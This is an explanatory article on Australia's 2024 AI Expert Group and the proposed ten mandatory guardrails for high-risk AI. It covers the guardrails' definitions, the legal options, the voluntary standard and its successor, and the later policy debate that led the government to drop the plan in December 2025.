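# Australia's AI Expert Group and the 2024 plan for mandatory AI guardrails

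## The expert group: its origin, members and influence

The AI Expert Group was a temporary panel of twelve specialists who advised Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources during 2024 on legal rules for high-risk uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science in Anthony Albanese's Labor government, set it up. In September 2024 the department published a proposals paper with ten "mandatory guardrails" for AI and asked for public comment. The government dropped that plan in December 2025 and chose to rely on existing laws.

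In Australian policy documents, a guardrail is a step an organisation takes to keep an AI system from doing harm, such as testing it before release or keeping records of how it works. Some guardrails are recommended practices, but the mandatory ones would have been legal duties. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources designed them to prevent harm, and they would have applied to developers and deployers of high-risk AI throughout a system's life. A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer uses one to provide a product or service. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software firm, the firm is the developer and the bank is the deployer.

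### The 2023 consultation and the interim response

The policy grew out of a public consultation, "Safe and Responsible AI in Australia", which the government opened in June 2023. *Australian Government’s interim response safe and responsible AI consultation*, by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals. Another 345 people attended virtual town halls, and more than 200 attended roundtables. The department concluded that existing regulation did not fully address the risks of AI. Submitters asked for further guardrails on legitimate but high-risk uses and raised the unforeseen risks of powerful "frontier" models, the most capable at any given time.

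The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. According to the law firm Mallesons in *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, the government now intended to regulate rather than rely on voluntary commitments alone. It had not decided whether to amend existing laws or take some other route. In the meantime, it promised a voluntary safety standard, work on labelling AI-generated material, and an expert group to advise on mandatory guardrails, as the technology news site iTnews reported in *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*.

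In *Online Safety Act Review* (2024), a submission to a review of online safety law, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the case for new duties that apply before AI causes harm. Many Australian laws, including consumer law, mainly offer redress after harm has happened. But AI can cause harm at a speed and scale that outrun enforcement, and people who do not know they are dealing with an AI system may never learn that it has harmed them, let alone seek a remedy. The department did not want the duties to cover every use of AI, because the risk depends on where the technology is used. Its example was a chatbot, which poses little risk in customer service but much more in health care, where a wrong recommendation could have serious consequences. Any such scheme therefore needs a workable test of what counts as high risk, and that question went to the expert group.

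### Task and term

The group's terms of reference, quoted by the Copyright Agency in *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), gave it the single task of advising the department on options for mandatory guardrails for the safe design, development and deployment of AI in high-risk settings. The terms also recorded that the government intended to create a permanent expert body later. The group could not make rules and was not asked to run a public inquiry.

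The expert group first met on 2 February 2024, and Husic announced it publicly on 14 February. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gave its end date as 30 June, a little under five months after the first meeting.

By June, the expert group had three questions to consider, according to the department's submission. The first was how to define high risk, including how to treat general-purpose AI, which has so many uses that no single application defines its risks. The second was which guardrails to choose. The department listed examples from overseas, including risk assessments, testing before deployment, human oversight, a way for people to challenge outcomes, and conformity assessments, which check that a system meets the required standard. The third was how to put the guardrails into law, with options ranging from adjusting existing laws to creating a dedicated Australian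 AI Act.

The group seems to have continued past its original deadline. David Pocock, an independent senator who sat on a Senate inquiry into AI, wrote in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024) that its term concluded in September 2024, citing the terms of reference on the department's website as of that November. This is consistent with a notice of 6 September in which one member's research centre still described that member as belonging to the group. An extension of two to three months would have kept the group going until the proposals paper was released on 5 September, or just after. The date of its last meeting does not appear to be public.

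### The twelve members

Husic named the members in *New artificial intelligence expert group* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). The grouping below follows the expertise he gave for each.

| Field | Member | Position or expertise in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Law, ethics and regulation | Angus Lang SC | Legal practitioner in intellectual property and AI |
| | Jeannie Paterson | Founding co-director, Centre for AI and Digital Ethics |
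| | Ed Santow | Co-founder, Human Technology Institute |
| | Nicolas Suzor | Researcher on the governance of digital technologies, Queensland University of Technology |
| | Kimberlee Weatherall | Chief investigator, ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) |
| Science and AI research | Bronwyn Fox | Chief scientist of CSIRO, the national science agency |
| | Simon Lucey | Director, Australian Institute for Machine Learning, University of Adelaide |
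| | Bill Simpson-Young | Co-founder and chief executive, Gradient Institute, which works on ethical AI |
| | Toby Walsh | AI researcher at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and Data61 |
| Standards | Aurélie Jacquet | Chair of Australia's national AI standards committee |
| Indigenous cultural and intellectual property | Terri Janke | International authority on the subject |
| Design | Peta Wyeth | Researcher on human-computer interaction and human-centred AI |

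Eight of the twelve members were professors. Going by Husic's descriptions, none came from a technology company, business association, trade union or consumer organisation. The department later wrote that the appointees spanned "industry, academia, and legal expertise", but none seems to have come from industry, unless that includes people such as Simpson-Young, who ran a research institute.

One industry body, the Australian Information Industry Association, did claim a place in the group. It called itself "an active participant" in its press release on the September proposals (AIIA, 2024), but it is not on the membership list. The most likely explanation is that it confused the group with a parallel project. The National AI Centre, a government-funded body that promotes the use of AI, was drafting the Voluntary AI Safety Standard at the time, and partners in its Responsible AI Network held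 roundtables on the draft in March 2024. The department listed the association among the participants, along with other business groups and the consumer organisation Choice, but it named no union there either.

### A "missed opportunity"

The federal opposition criticised the group's schedule but not its members. Cyber Daily's *Australian government stands up new expert AI group* (2024) reported the reactions of two shadow ministers under the label "missed opportunity". Paul Fletcher, the opposition's digital economy spokesman, called the members esteemed but asked how anyone could expect serious policy advice from a body due to close on 30 June. David Coleman, the communications spokesman, wanted "outcomes, not process". When the proposals came out in September, Fletcher and Coleman complained in *Labor continues its go slow approach to AI* (2024) that seven months of work had produced another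 discussion paper.

The complaint about the deadline had some merit, and the later end date suggests that the government came to see the original one as too tight. The September complaint is weaker, because the group's task was to advise on options ahead of public consultation, and a paper setting out options for consultation followed. Whether the government should have been legislating by then is a fair question, but it is a question for ministers, who had chosen that sequence in January.

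### How much influence the group had

Those closest to the work have described the group's role differently. The department said that it developed the guardrails "in consultation with" the group. The ADM+S Centre, the research centre to which Weatherall, Suzor and Paterson belonged, wrote in *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024) that the group had "led the development" of the proposal, although it opened the same article by saying that the department developed the paper and the group assisted. AIIA wrote that the group had "delivered" the proposal.

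The department's wording and the opening line of the ADM+S article fit the known facts best. The department wrote the paper, published it under its own name and ran the consultation. A research centre has an interest in its members' prominence, and the industry association was claiming a share of the credit.

The three questions that the group was considering in June match the three parts of the September paper: a definition of high-risk AI, a list of guardrails, and a set of legal routes that included a dedicated act. So the group worked on the substance of the proposals while the department was forming them. But the match is weak evidence of who supplied the answers, because the department had chosen the questions and drew its examples of guardrails from overseas, where the European Union and Canada were already preparing binding rules. The department might have produced much the same paper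 without the group.

None of the group's advice appears to have been made public, and Walsh has since described this kind of advice as given in private. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell where the department followed the members, where it overruled them, or whether the twelve agreed with one another.

In February 2026 Walsh said that the government had ignored "almost all" of his advice, according to Information Age, the news site of the Australian Computer Society. That advice included his view that Australia needed dedicated AI legislation. His remark and the claim that the group led the work are often contrasted, but they concern different stages. An Australian AI Act was one of three options in the September 2024 consultation, so Walsh's position had at least got that far. Fifteen months later the government chose to rely on existing laws and dropped the mandatory guardrails. Walsh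 was speaking for himself, and other members may judge their record differently. The available evidence suggests that the group played a real part in developing the proposals but had almost no part in the decision to drop them.

### The permanent body that never met

In the May 2024 budget, the government announced a permanent AI Advisory Body to carry on the temporary group's role, with expertise from civil society, industry and academia, a wider mix than the first group had. The budget papers, as quoted in Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025), set aside $21.6 million to "establish and reshape" the National AI Centre as well as to create the advisory body, and the department linked the money to moving the centre into the department. Press reports have often given the full sum as the cost of the advisory body, which overstates it. How much the body would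 have received is unclear.

Recruitment stopped after the nominees had been chosen. The department narrowed 275 applicants to 12 nominees, according to documents that the government released under a Senate order and Information Age reported on. Husic contacted the 12 in February 2025 to collect the paperwork for their appointments, but they then heard nothing for six months. Husic left the portfolio in May, and Tim Ayres took over.

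The government scrapped the planned body in August 2025. The ABC News report *AI body suddenly scrapped after 15 months spent finding experts* (Evans, 2026) quoted an email of 7 August in which an adviser to Ayres asked when officials would tell the candidates of "the minister's decision". The department proposed to tell the 12 nominees itself and have its contractor write to the other applicants. The minister's office agreed to the department telling the nominees but refused to let the contractor write to the others, so more than 260 unsuccessful applicants received no notice. Selection had cost $188,337 for advertising, recruitment, background checks and independent advice on the fairness of the process.

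The public learned of the decision four months later. In written answers to questions from the Liberal senator Jane Hume, the department said that appointments to the body would not proceed. Startup Daily reported the answers on 11 December 2025, the week after the government released its National AI Plan, which did not mention the body.

The government's reasons shifted somewhat over that period. In August the minister's office gave officials talking points in case nominees asked. Evans reported that these cited the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" and the need to reconsider how the government obtained expert advice. They also listed other sources of expertise, namely the economic reform roundtables and inquiries by the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory agency. In December a spokesperson for Ayres said that a "more dynamic" approach had superseded the group. It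 centred on the new AI Safety Institute, a unit inside the department that would test AI systems with its own staff and not rely "solely" on outsiders. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, explained more fully that the government wanted every existing agency to take responsibility for AI in its own field, rather than create a single new authority.

Building technical skill inside government makes sense, since a panel of part-time advisers cannot test a model. But an outside panel does a different job from an internal institute, because its members can tell the minister that a policy is wrong without risking their careers, while departmental staff answer to the minister. In its published reasons, the government did not explain why it could not have had both. Critics included the opposition's industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, who called the decision a "kick in the teeth" for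 business, and Pocock, who urged ministers to listen more to independent researchers and civil society.

Walsh responded on 25 February 2026 in a speech at the National Press Club in Canberra, a day after the ABC's report on the cancelled body. He argued that Australia was investing too little in AI's benefits and regulating its harms too weakly, a theme reflected in the title of UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026). According to Burgess's *Australia at risk of 'supercharged' harm from unregulated AI, Toby Walsh warns* (2026), he said Canada had spent six times as much as Australia over five years and Singapore, with a far smaller population, 15 times as much. He also spoke of AI-enabled scams and of chatbots that flatter vulnerable users, and he feared that Australia would repeat with AI the mistakes it had made with social media.

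Walsh argued that new harms need new laws, and gave the example of the law Australia had to pass against distributing deepfake nudes, sexual images faked with AI. The example only partly supports him, because it shows a gap in existing law that Parliament could close with a specific offence. That is roughly how the government says it will deal with other gaps as they appear. Showing that Australia needs a general AI law would require examples of harms that spread too fast to be handled this way. The department made this argument in 2024, and Walsh's comparison with social media leads to the same argument.

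Walsh had welcomed the AI Safety Institute when ministers announced it. On the advisory body, however, Information Age reported that he asked why ministers would not want independent advice that came "at no cost, and in private". He said that he and his colleagues from the expert group would keep advising the government whether it wanted them to or not, but would now do so in public, which he expected ministers to find "much more uncomfortable" than he would.

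## The September 2024 proposals and the voluntary standard

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), and the Voluntary AI Safety Standard on 5 September 2024. The paper contained sixteen questions for the public about the definition of high-risk AI, the guardrails and the legal options for mandating them. The standard contained much the same practices as the proposed guardrails, but as advice that organisations could follow immediately.

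### Why the government wanted new duties

The department accepted that existing laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, dealt with some of AI's risks, but it held that the regulatory system as a whole was not fit for purpose. Many of those laws are based on the assumption that people make the decisions, but an AI system can decide without a person and in ways that nobody can fully trace. The expert group agreed that such features set AI apart from other software and justified a specific regulatory response.

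The department also pointed to practical gaps. People who suspect that an AI system has harmed them may be unable to prove it, because they cannot see how it reached its result. Most existing duties fall on the businesses that use AI, even though developers choose the training data and the system's design. Powers and penalties also vary between sectors, so a safeguard that applies in medicine may not exist in hiring.

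The department had already argued, in its submission on online safety law, that remedies applied after AI causes harm come too late. It now added that some harms could be catastrophic, that some affect whole groups or society, and that lawsuits are a slow and costly way to change an industry's behaviour. Australia already requires medicines and medical devices to meet safety rules before they reach the market, and the department wanted something similar for high-risk AI. It also argued on economic grounds that low public trust was slowing the adoption of AI and that clear rules might raise that trust.

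To show that the harm was real, the department cited an Amazon hiring program that favoured men, the arrest of an innocent African American man whom facial recognition software had misidentified, and almost 150,000 new deepfake pornographic videos in nine months of 2023. But many of its cases came from overseas, and Australian law already prohibits some of the conduct, such as sex discrimination in hiring. The better argument for new duties was that breaches are hard to detect and prove, and that few rules apply to developers.

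### What counts as high-risk

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed two ways to classify AI as high-risk. One applies to AI systems whose uses are known or foreseeable, and the other to general-purpose AI.

For a known use, the organisation would assess the risk of harm to:

- a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations, where nothing justifies the interference
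- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position or reputation, or something of similar weight, such as access to housing or credit
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law.

It would then weigh how severe and extensive those harms might be, including how many people would be affected, how likely the harm is and whether some groups would suffer more than others. For example, using facial recognition to unlock a phone would probably fall outside the category, but using it to decide who may receive a government service could fall within it.

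The test has no fixed threshold, which makes it flexible but hard to apply consistently. It may also have a loophole, because judging severity includes considering how well the organisation's own safeguards work. A company confident in its safeguards could conclude that its system is not high-risk and that the guardrails do not apply, and nobody outside the company would necessarily check that judgement.

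The European Union and Canada had chosen lists instead. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists high-risk uses in fields such as employment, education, essential services, policing and border control. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, then before its parliament, had a similar but shorter list, which left out education and borders but included the moderation of online content. The department worried that a list would catch harmless uses within a risky field, a problem the EU handles with exemptions for minor tasks. But a list also makes it easier for businesses to see whether the rules apply to them, and the department asked respondents whether they would prefer one.

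The department relied on a definition of the technology itself for general-purpose AI, whose uses nobody can fully foresee. It defined a general-purpose model as one "capable of being used, or capable of being adapted for use" for many purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. Under this wording, adapted from Canada's bill, a model qualifies based on what it can do, regardless of what its developer intended.

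The department proposed applying the guardrails to every general-purpose model and asked whether that was right. It suggested narrower tests, such as advice from a scientific panel or a threshold for computing power (it mentioned 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations). Canada's bill covered all general-purpose models, while the EU placed basic duties on all of them and heavier ones on those that posed "systemic risk".

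The department said the category was only for advanced, highly capable models, but its definition sets no minimum level of capability. A small, freely available language model could meet it and be subject to the same duties as the most powerful commercial systems. The department seems to have seen the problem, since it invited suggestions for a lighter set of guardrails for some models.

### The ten mandatory guardrails

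The guardrails would have applied to AI in high-risk settings and to general-purpose models. The department divided the duties as follows.

| Guardrail | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish governance policies, staff roles and a plan for complying with the law | Publish the same, including who oversees the system in use |
| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks, including foreseeable risks of general-purpose models | Follow the developer's instructions, manage the risks of the particular use and watch for new ones |
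| 3. Data and security | Check the quality and origin of training and test data, and store it securely | Check and protect any data it adds |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test the model against measures suited to its purpose, and keep improving the system after release | Monitor the system in use |
| 5. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand it and step in | Train the people who oversee it |
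| 6. Informing people | Build in ways to label AI-generated content, where feasible | Tell people when AI is making decisions about them or interacting with them, and try to label its output |
| 7. Challenge | No duty listed | Set up a way for people to complain or contest a result |
| 8. Sharing information | Tell deployers what the system can do, its limits and its risks | Report incidents and new risks to the developer |
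| 9. Records | Document design, data, training and testing | Keep records of deployment and use |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show that the system meets the guardrails before deployment | Possibly obtain a new assessment after retraining or changing the system |

The department proposed giving each duty to the organisation best placed to deal with the risk, based on who had the necessary information and who could change the system. A developer keeps control of its model if it runs the model on its own computers and sells access, but deployers can alter a model that is released openly. The department had not settled how much a deployer could change before taking on a developer's duties.

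The proposals would have required developers to obtain their data legally, disclose its sources and keep child sexual abuse material out of it. Developers of general-purpose models would also have had to run adversarial tests, deliberately trying to bring out dangerous behaviour. Any organisation training a very large model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have had to tell the government. The human oversight requirement was more flexible. Where a person could not supervise a system in real time, it would have been enough for someone to be able to review and reverse its decisions.

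The conformity assessment guardrail would test compliance with the other nine. An organisation would have to pass an assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market, and repeat it periodically. It would receive a certificate that it could show the public. The department left open whether the developer, an independent assessor or a government body would do the assessment, and noted that the choice might depend on how many qualified assessors were available. This choice would greatly affect how strict the scheme was, because a certificate that a developer awards itself is worth much less than an independent one.

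### An illustration: a tool that ranks job applicants

If a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview, the firm is the developer and the chain is the deployer. The department discussed a similar tool, an automated CV scanner that decides whether someone is suitable for a job, and classed it as high-risk.

The tool could discriminate by sex, race, age or disability, which puts applicants' rights at risk. Health and safety are less relevant. Losing the chance of a job affects a person significantly even if it changes no legal right. A bias learned from past hiring would disadvantage whole groups, and the effect on society would grow if many large employers bought the same tool. The harm could also be severe, because a chain with thousands of applicants could repeat one error thousands of times before anyone noticed. Under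 the principles, the tool is very likely high-risk. This would be less clear if a recruiter read every application and treated the ranking as a minor aid.

Under the guardrails, the software firm would publish its governance arrangements, assess the risk of bias and check whether its training data represented likely applicants. It would test whether the tool ranked equally qualified men and women differently, and design it so that a recruiter could understand and override a ranking. It would also explain the tool's limits to the chain, document its work and complete a conformity assessment before the chain started using the tool.

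The chain would put someone in charge of the tool, train its recruiters and monitor the results for bias. It would tell applicants that AI had a part in the decision and let them challenge it. It would keep its own records and report problems to the software firm. If it retrained the tool on its own past hiring decisions, it would have to check that data too, and the tool might need a new assessment.

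Discrimination law already forbids the chain from rejecting applicants because of their sex or race. The guardrails would mostly add evidence. A rejected applicant would know that AI was involved and have somewhere to complain, and a regulator could ask to see the test results.

### Three ways to put the guardrails into law

The department described three legal routes and did not choose between them.

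Under the option of **amending existing laws one by one**, each agency would add the guardrails to the laws it looks after. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, firms in a single sector would face less duplication, and the government could learn as it went. But agencies might define high-risk AI differently or give the work low priority, and the process could be slow. Duties that apply before an AI system is released could be imposed only where the existing law allowed for them. In the hiring example, the supermarket chain might face new rules while the software firm faced none.

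**Framework legislation.** Parliament would pass one law containing the definitions and guardrails, which would take effect only as Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would then enforce the guardrails with their existing penalties. The whole economy would share common terms, and companies would find it harder to exploit differences between laws. Gaps would remain wherever current laws do not apply, including among developers, and several agencies would have to change their laws at about the same time.

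**A single new AI Act** would set duties that applied directly, and an independent regulator, either new or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce them. Where a sector's own law already met the standard, as the rules on medical devices might, that law would take precedence. The department expected this option to give the most consistent definitions and enforcement, and it was the only one designed to cover developers across the economy. Its drawbacks were possible overlap with other laws, the need for regulators to coordinate, and the time and money it would take to set up the regulator.

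The department declared no preference, but its analysis leaned towards the AI Act. The department thought careful drafting could reduce the Act's problems of overlap and coordination, while it attributed the gaps in the other two options to the limits of existing law. It also noted that the one-by-one approach might need parts of another option to introduce economy-wide duties that apply before AI systems are released.

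### The Voluntary AI Safety Standard

The National AI Centre prepared the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published under its own name. According to the standard's acknowledgements, three partners contributed extensively to writing it: the Human Technology Institute, the Gradient Institute and Data61, CSIRO's digital research arm. Members of the expert group had ties to all three, though that does not show that they worked on the standard.

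The standard was for every organisation, whether or not its use of AI was high-risk. The first version focused on deployers, because most Australian businesses using AI were deployers and they needed guidance most. More technical advice for developers was to follow in the next version. The standard included guidance on what deployers should ask of their suppliers and write into contracts, which gave deployers some influence over developers without any new law.

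Nine of the voluntary standard's ten guardrails closely matched the mandatory ones. The tenth replaced the mandatory scheme's conformity assessment with a request that organisations engage with the people their AI might affect, find out what they needed, and look for bias and barriers to access. The mandatory proposals also encouraged this kind of engagement, mainly as part of risk management, but did not give it a guardrail of its own. The voluntary standard prepared organisations for future assessments by asking them to keep good records.

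The voluntary standard did not include a conformity assessment, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. An Australian company selling such a system in the EU therefore could not comply with the Act just by following the standard. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources overstated the standard's effect when it told businesses, on its web page for the standard, that following it would also put them in compliance with international laws.

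The standard created no legal duties, but the department presented it as preparation for them. An organisation that adopted it in 2024 would have a head start if the mandatory guardrails became law.

### From ten guardrails to six practices

On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre published a shorter successor. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) reduced the ten guardrails to six practices:

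1. Decide who is accountable.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly.
3. Measure and manage risks.
4. Share essential information.
5. Test and monitor.
6. Maintain human control.

The guidance comes in two versions. "Foundations" is for organisations that are new to AI and suggests simple first steps, such as appointing a senior person to take charge of AI and keeping a register of the systems in use. The Gradient Institute reported in *New Guidance for AI Adoption* that it helped to develop this version. "Implementation practices" gives specialists more detailed instructions and adds the promised advice for developers. Stakeholder engagement, formerly the tenth guardrail, is now part of the second practice. Conformity assessment is still missing, although Foundations advises organisations to consider independent testing for riskier uses.

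Law firms disagreed slightly about what the change meant. In *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025), Allens wrote that the guidance "updates (and replaces)" the standard and saw this as a sign that the framework was maturing. In *Australia launches new AI guidance*, White & Case found it somewhat surprising that the government had replaced the standard after only a year, and thought the move cast doubt on the mandatory guardrails.

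The National AI Centre had a more ordinary explanation. It had started work on the new version in late 2024, as planned, and most of the industry representatives it consulted wanted something simpler, particularly for small businesses. That accounts for the timing and the shorter list. But White & Case had a point, because the 2024 standard indicated what future legislation might look like, while Foundations does not mention the mandatory guardrails, which the government dropped six weeks later.

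There is little direct evidence of how many organisations used either document. The National AI Centre reported that technical experts and companies with more AI experience had found the standard useful for checking their own practices, but it gave no number of users.

The closest measure is Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), a survey of 418 people responsible for AI in their organisations. The National AI Centre sponsored the survey, and Fifth Quadrant revised the index that year to follow the standard's ten guardrails. According to the National AI Centre's summary, 12% of organisations were in the "leading" group for responsible AI, up four percentage points from 2024. While 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, only 29% had put the relevant practices in place. Confidence had fallen among organisations with 20 to 99 employees.

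These figures describe responsible AI practice in general, and a company could have good practices without having read the standard. Changes to the index also make the comparison with 2024 less certain. In *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, Fifth Quadrant also reported that nearly 250 organisations had completed an online self-assessment based on the index, and took this as a strong sign of interest. Those organisations chose to take part, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most. The gap between 78% and 29% is more informative because it suggests that many organisations agreed with the principles behind the standard but had not acted on them a year after its release.

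## The dispute over the guardrails and the decision to drop them

The public had four weeks to comment on the proposals paper. The Human Technology Institute, the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) and the employers' association Ai Group made submissions on 4 October 2024. An AI safety group complained in *Mandatory Guardrails*, a summary of its submission, that the government had allowed less than half the time it had given for the 2023 consultation.

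At this stage the argument was mostly about which rules to make. Even the AIIA, which represents technology companies, accepted a narrow version of framework legislation. A more serious challenge came in 2025 from the Productivity Commission, which the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had asked to find reforms that would raise productivity. In its interim report that August, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the commission advised the government to pause the guardrails.

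### The Senate committee's recommendations

The strongest official support for binding rules came from Parliament. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, in its *Final report* (2024), made 13 recommendations in November. Four of them concerned the law on high-risk AI:

- **Recommendation 1:** introduce "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" for high-risk uses, in line with the department's option of a single AI Act.
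- **Recommendation 2:** define high-risk uses by principles, and add a "non-exhaustive list" that names particular high-risk uses.
- **Recommendation 3:** ensure that this list explicitly includes general-purpose models, such as large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.
- **Recommendation 5:** ensure that the definition clearly includes AI that affects people's rights at work, whether the government defines high risk by principles or by a list.

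The committee's two opposition members, McGrath and Reynolds, disagreed in their *Dissenting report*. They would accept an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They also opposed the workplace recommendation as red tape. They called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace", although the step they asked for would take more time.

### Whether existing laws already cover AI harms

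The Productivity Commission argued that few of AI's risks are wholly new, and that AI mostly makes old harms, such as fraud and fake sexual images, easier to commit and more common. On this view, the law should forbid the harm whatever tool someone uses. A ban on discrimination in hiring, for example, applies to both a manager and a ranking program, and it will still apply when a newer technology replaces AI. The Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), added that the guardrails regulated processes such as testing and record-keeping, and so did not directly prevent harm.

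There is good evidence that existing law already covers many uses of AI. The regulator of medicines and medical devices reviewed its own legislation in 2025 and found it "largely appropriate" for AI, although terms such as "manufacturer" might need amending. The Treasury found a similar problem with "manufacturer" in consumer law. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), supported the guardrails but said they overlapped heavily with the Privacy Act. That Act already requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure, which was also part of the data guardrail.

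Supporters of binding rules replied that a law can apply to AI and still be hard to use. Angus, Bailo, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024), thirteen researchers mostly from the ADM+S Centre, made this case in their submission to the 2024 consultation. They shared the department's view that most Australian laws offer remedies only after the event. The centre later told the commission that the complexity and opacity of AI systems made it "extremely difficult" to apply any existing law. The Law Council of Australia, in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), also supported the emphasis on prevention, provided the rules could adapt to new technology.

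The Human Technology Institute, whose co-director Ed Santow sat on the expert group, took no position in 2024 on whether Australia needed AI-specific law. It assumed that the government would go ahead with the scheme and concentrated on how to make it work. To address the problem of proof, it proposed that anyone responsible for a decision made with AI be legally liable for the decision's effects unless they could show otherwise. A job applicant rejected by a ranking program, for example, would not first have to work out whether the employer or the software firm was to blame.

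The commission accepted that AI could make liability harder to establish, but thought that the remedy would vary from one law to another and that the guardrails would be unnecessary in some cases and insufficient in others. This is a fair objection to relying on the guardrails alone, but a less convincing reason to do without them, because testing and records provide the evidence that a regulator or court needs to enforce a ban on the harm itself.

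The commission also accepted that technology-neutral law is not always enough, citing the design rules that a vehicle model must meet before anyone can import it. That example helps the other side, and the department had made a similar comparison with medicines and medical devices. Both sides therefore agreed that some products need checks before they reach the market, but disagreed about whether high-risk AI was one of them. Reviews by individual agencies can resolve that question for medical devices, but are less likely to do so for the developer of a model that thousands of businesses use, because no single agency is responsible for such developers.

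### Defining "high-risk" and "general-purpose" AI

The Reserve Bank of Australia made the clearest criticism of the definitions in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, though it had no preferred legal option and made no formal recommendations. The department distinguished general-purpose AI, which people could adapt for many purposes, from narrow AI, which they would have to redesign. The bank could not see where adapting ended and redesigning began. It gave the example of a logistic regression, a basic statistical method, built to classify flowers, which someone could rework to classify trees. If that counts as adaptation, the flower classifier is general-purpose AI and would need to meet the guardrails.

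The bank had a similar worry about high-risk uses. Economists often use a model's output as one of many inputs to a forecast or policy decision, and the bank could not tell how much the result had to depend on the model before the use became high-risk. It feared that cautious organisations would stop using such models.

The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), pointed out that the department had also not made clear whether a system was high-risk if it raised concerns under one of the principles, several or all of them. AIIA argued that if one was enough, harmless systems could count as high-risk under the principles on human rights and on harm to society. It opposed treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk, since many customer service chatbots do little harm. It wanted a short list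 of high-risk uses and a threshold of "clear and imminent" harm.

That threshold would be easier to apply but would exclude too much. A biased hiring program can do serious damage without putting anyone in imminent danger. AIIA itself said the list should cover clear risks to human rights and privacy, which are often not imminent.

The Human Technology Institute agreed that "high-risk AI" had no settled legal meaning, but it treated this as a drafting problem. It suggested borrowing a definition of AI from a law such as the EU's AI Act. To define harm, it would start from the human rights that Parliament listed in a 2011 statute, since courts have interpreted those rights for decades. An organisation unsure of its own assessment could ask an independent authority to review it. The review would help a company in doubt, but it would not catch one that was confident in a mistaken low-risk rating.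 Angus and colleagues proposed putting the details into binding rules that the government could update without passing a new Act.

Most of these problems look fixable. Setting a minimum level of capability would exclude the flower classifier, and the department had suggested a threshold based on computing power. Examples would help with borderline uses, which is why the Senate committee and AIIA both wanted principles combined with a list, though they disagreed about the list's length.

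There was also a disagreement over whether the guardrails should cover large language models, which better drafting could not settle. The Productivity Commission objected that the proposal's definition might capture common tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, whereas the Senate committee had recommended explicitly including large language models.

### Whether binding rules slow adoption or build trust

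The Productivity Commission's main evidence that regulation can hold back innovation came from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law with large fines. Studies that it cited found that, after the law took effect:

- European firms cut the data they stored by 26% relative to American firms
- investment in technology ventures fell by 24% relative to the United States
- the number of new apps entering the global market fell by half.

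These effects are large, but they are weak evidence about the guardrails. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, while most of the guardrails' burden would have fallen on high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The commission also acknowledged that most of the studies covered a short period and that the effects may have faded as firms adapted.

The commission also heard from Australian businesses. AIIA described a "wait-and-see" effect on investment while companies waited for the government to decide. MYOB, an accounting software company, wanted to know the timetable for the guardrails and who would be legally responsible. Montu, a health company, feared excessive regulation but said that having no clear rules "creates risks of its own". Much of this is a complaint about uncertainty, which the government could have reduced either by passing a clear law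 or by dropping the plan. The commission disagreed, arguing that a new law would itself create uncertainty until courts had interpreted it.

The opposing argument was that people will not use AI they do not trust. The commission accepted part of this, writing that consistent and reliable regulation can promote trust and make businesses more willing to invest. Public concern was high. In a 2023 survey by the OAIC, 43% of Australians named AI's use of their personal information as one of their biggest privacy risks. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) reported in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released* that more than 75% wanted AI regulation. But these surveys did not test whether regulation would lead people to use AI more.

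Australia's own record is inconclusive. The commission found that Australian businesses seemed to be adopting AI more slowly than those in comparable countries. Australia had no mandatory guardrails at the time, so the cost of complying with them cannot be the reason, although the prospect of new rules might have contributed. The commission was unsure how much policy affected adoption and suggested that low business investment in general might be part of the explanation.

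The guardrails would probably have burdened small firms more than large ones. Submissions to the commission suggested that larger organisations already followed similar practices, so their extra costs might have been modest. AIIA asked for regulatory sandboxes, in which a small company can test a product without meeting every rule at once, and the Human Technology Institute asked for practical guidance and support. Both assumed that the government could lower the cost of compliance without dropping the rules.

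### The Productivity Commission's advice

In August 2025, the commission recommended that agencies finish reviewing existing laws for gaps that AI had created. It said the government should make AI-specific rules only as a last resort, where it could not adapt existing frameworks sufficiently and technology-neutral rules were not feasible. It also recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails until the reviews were complete.

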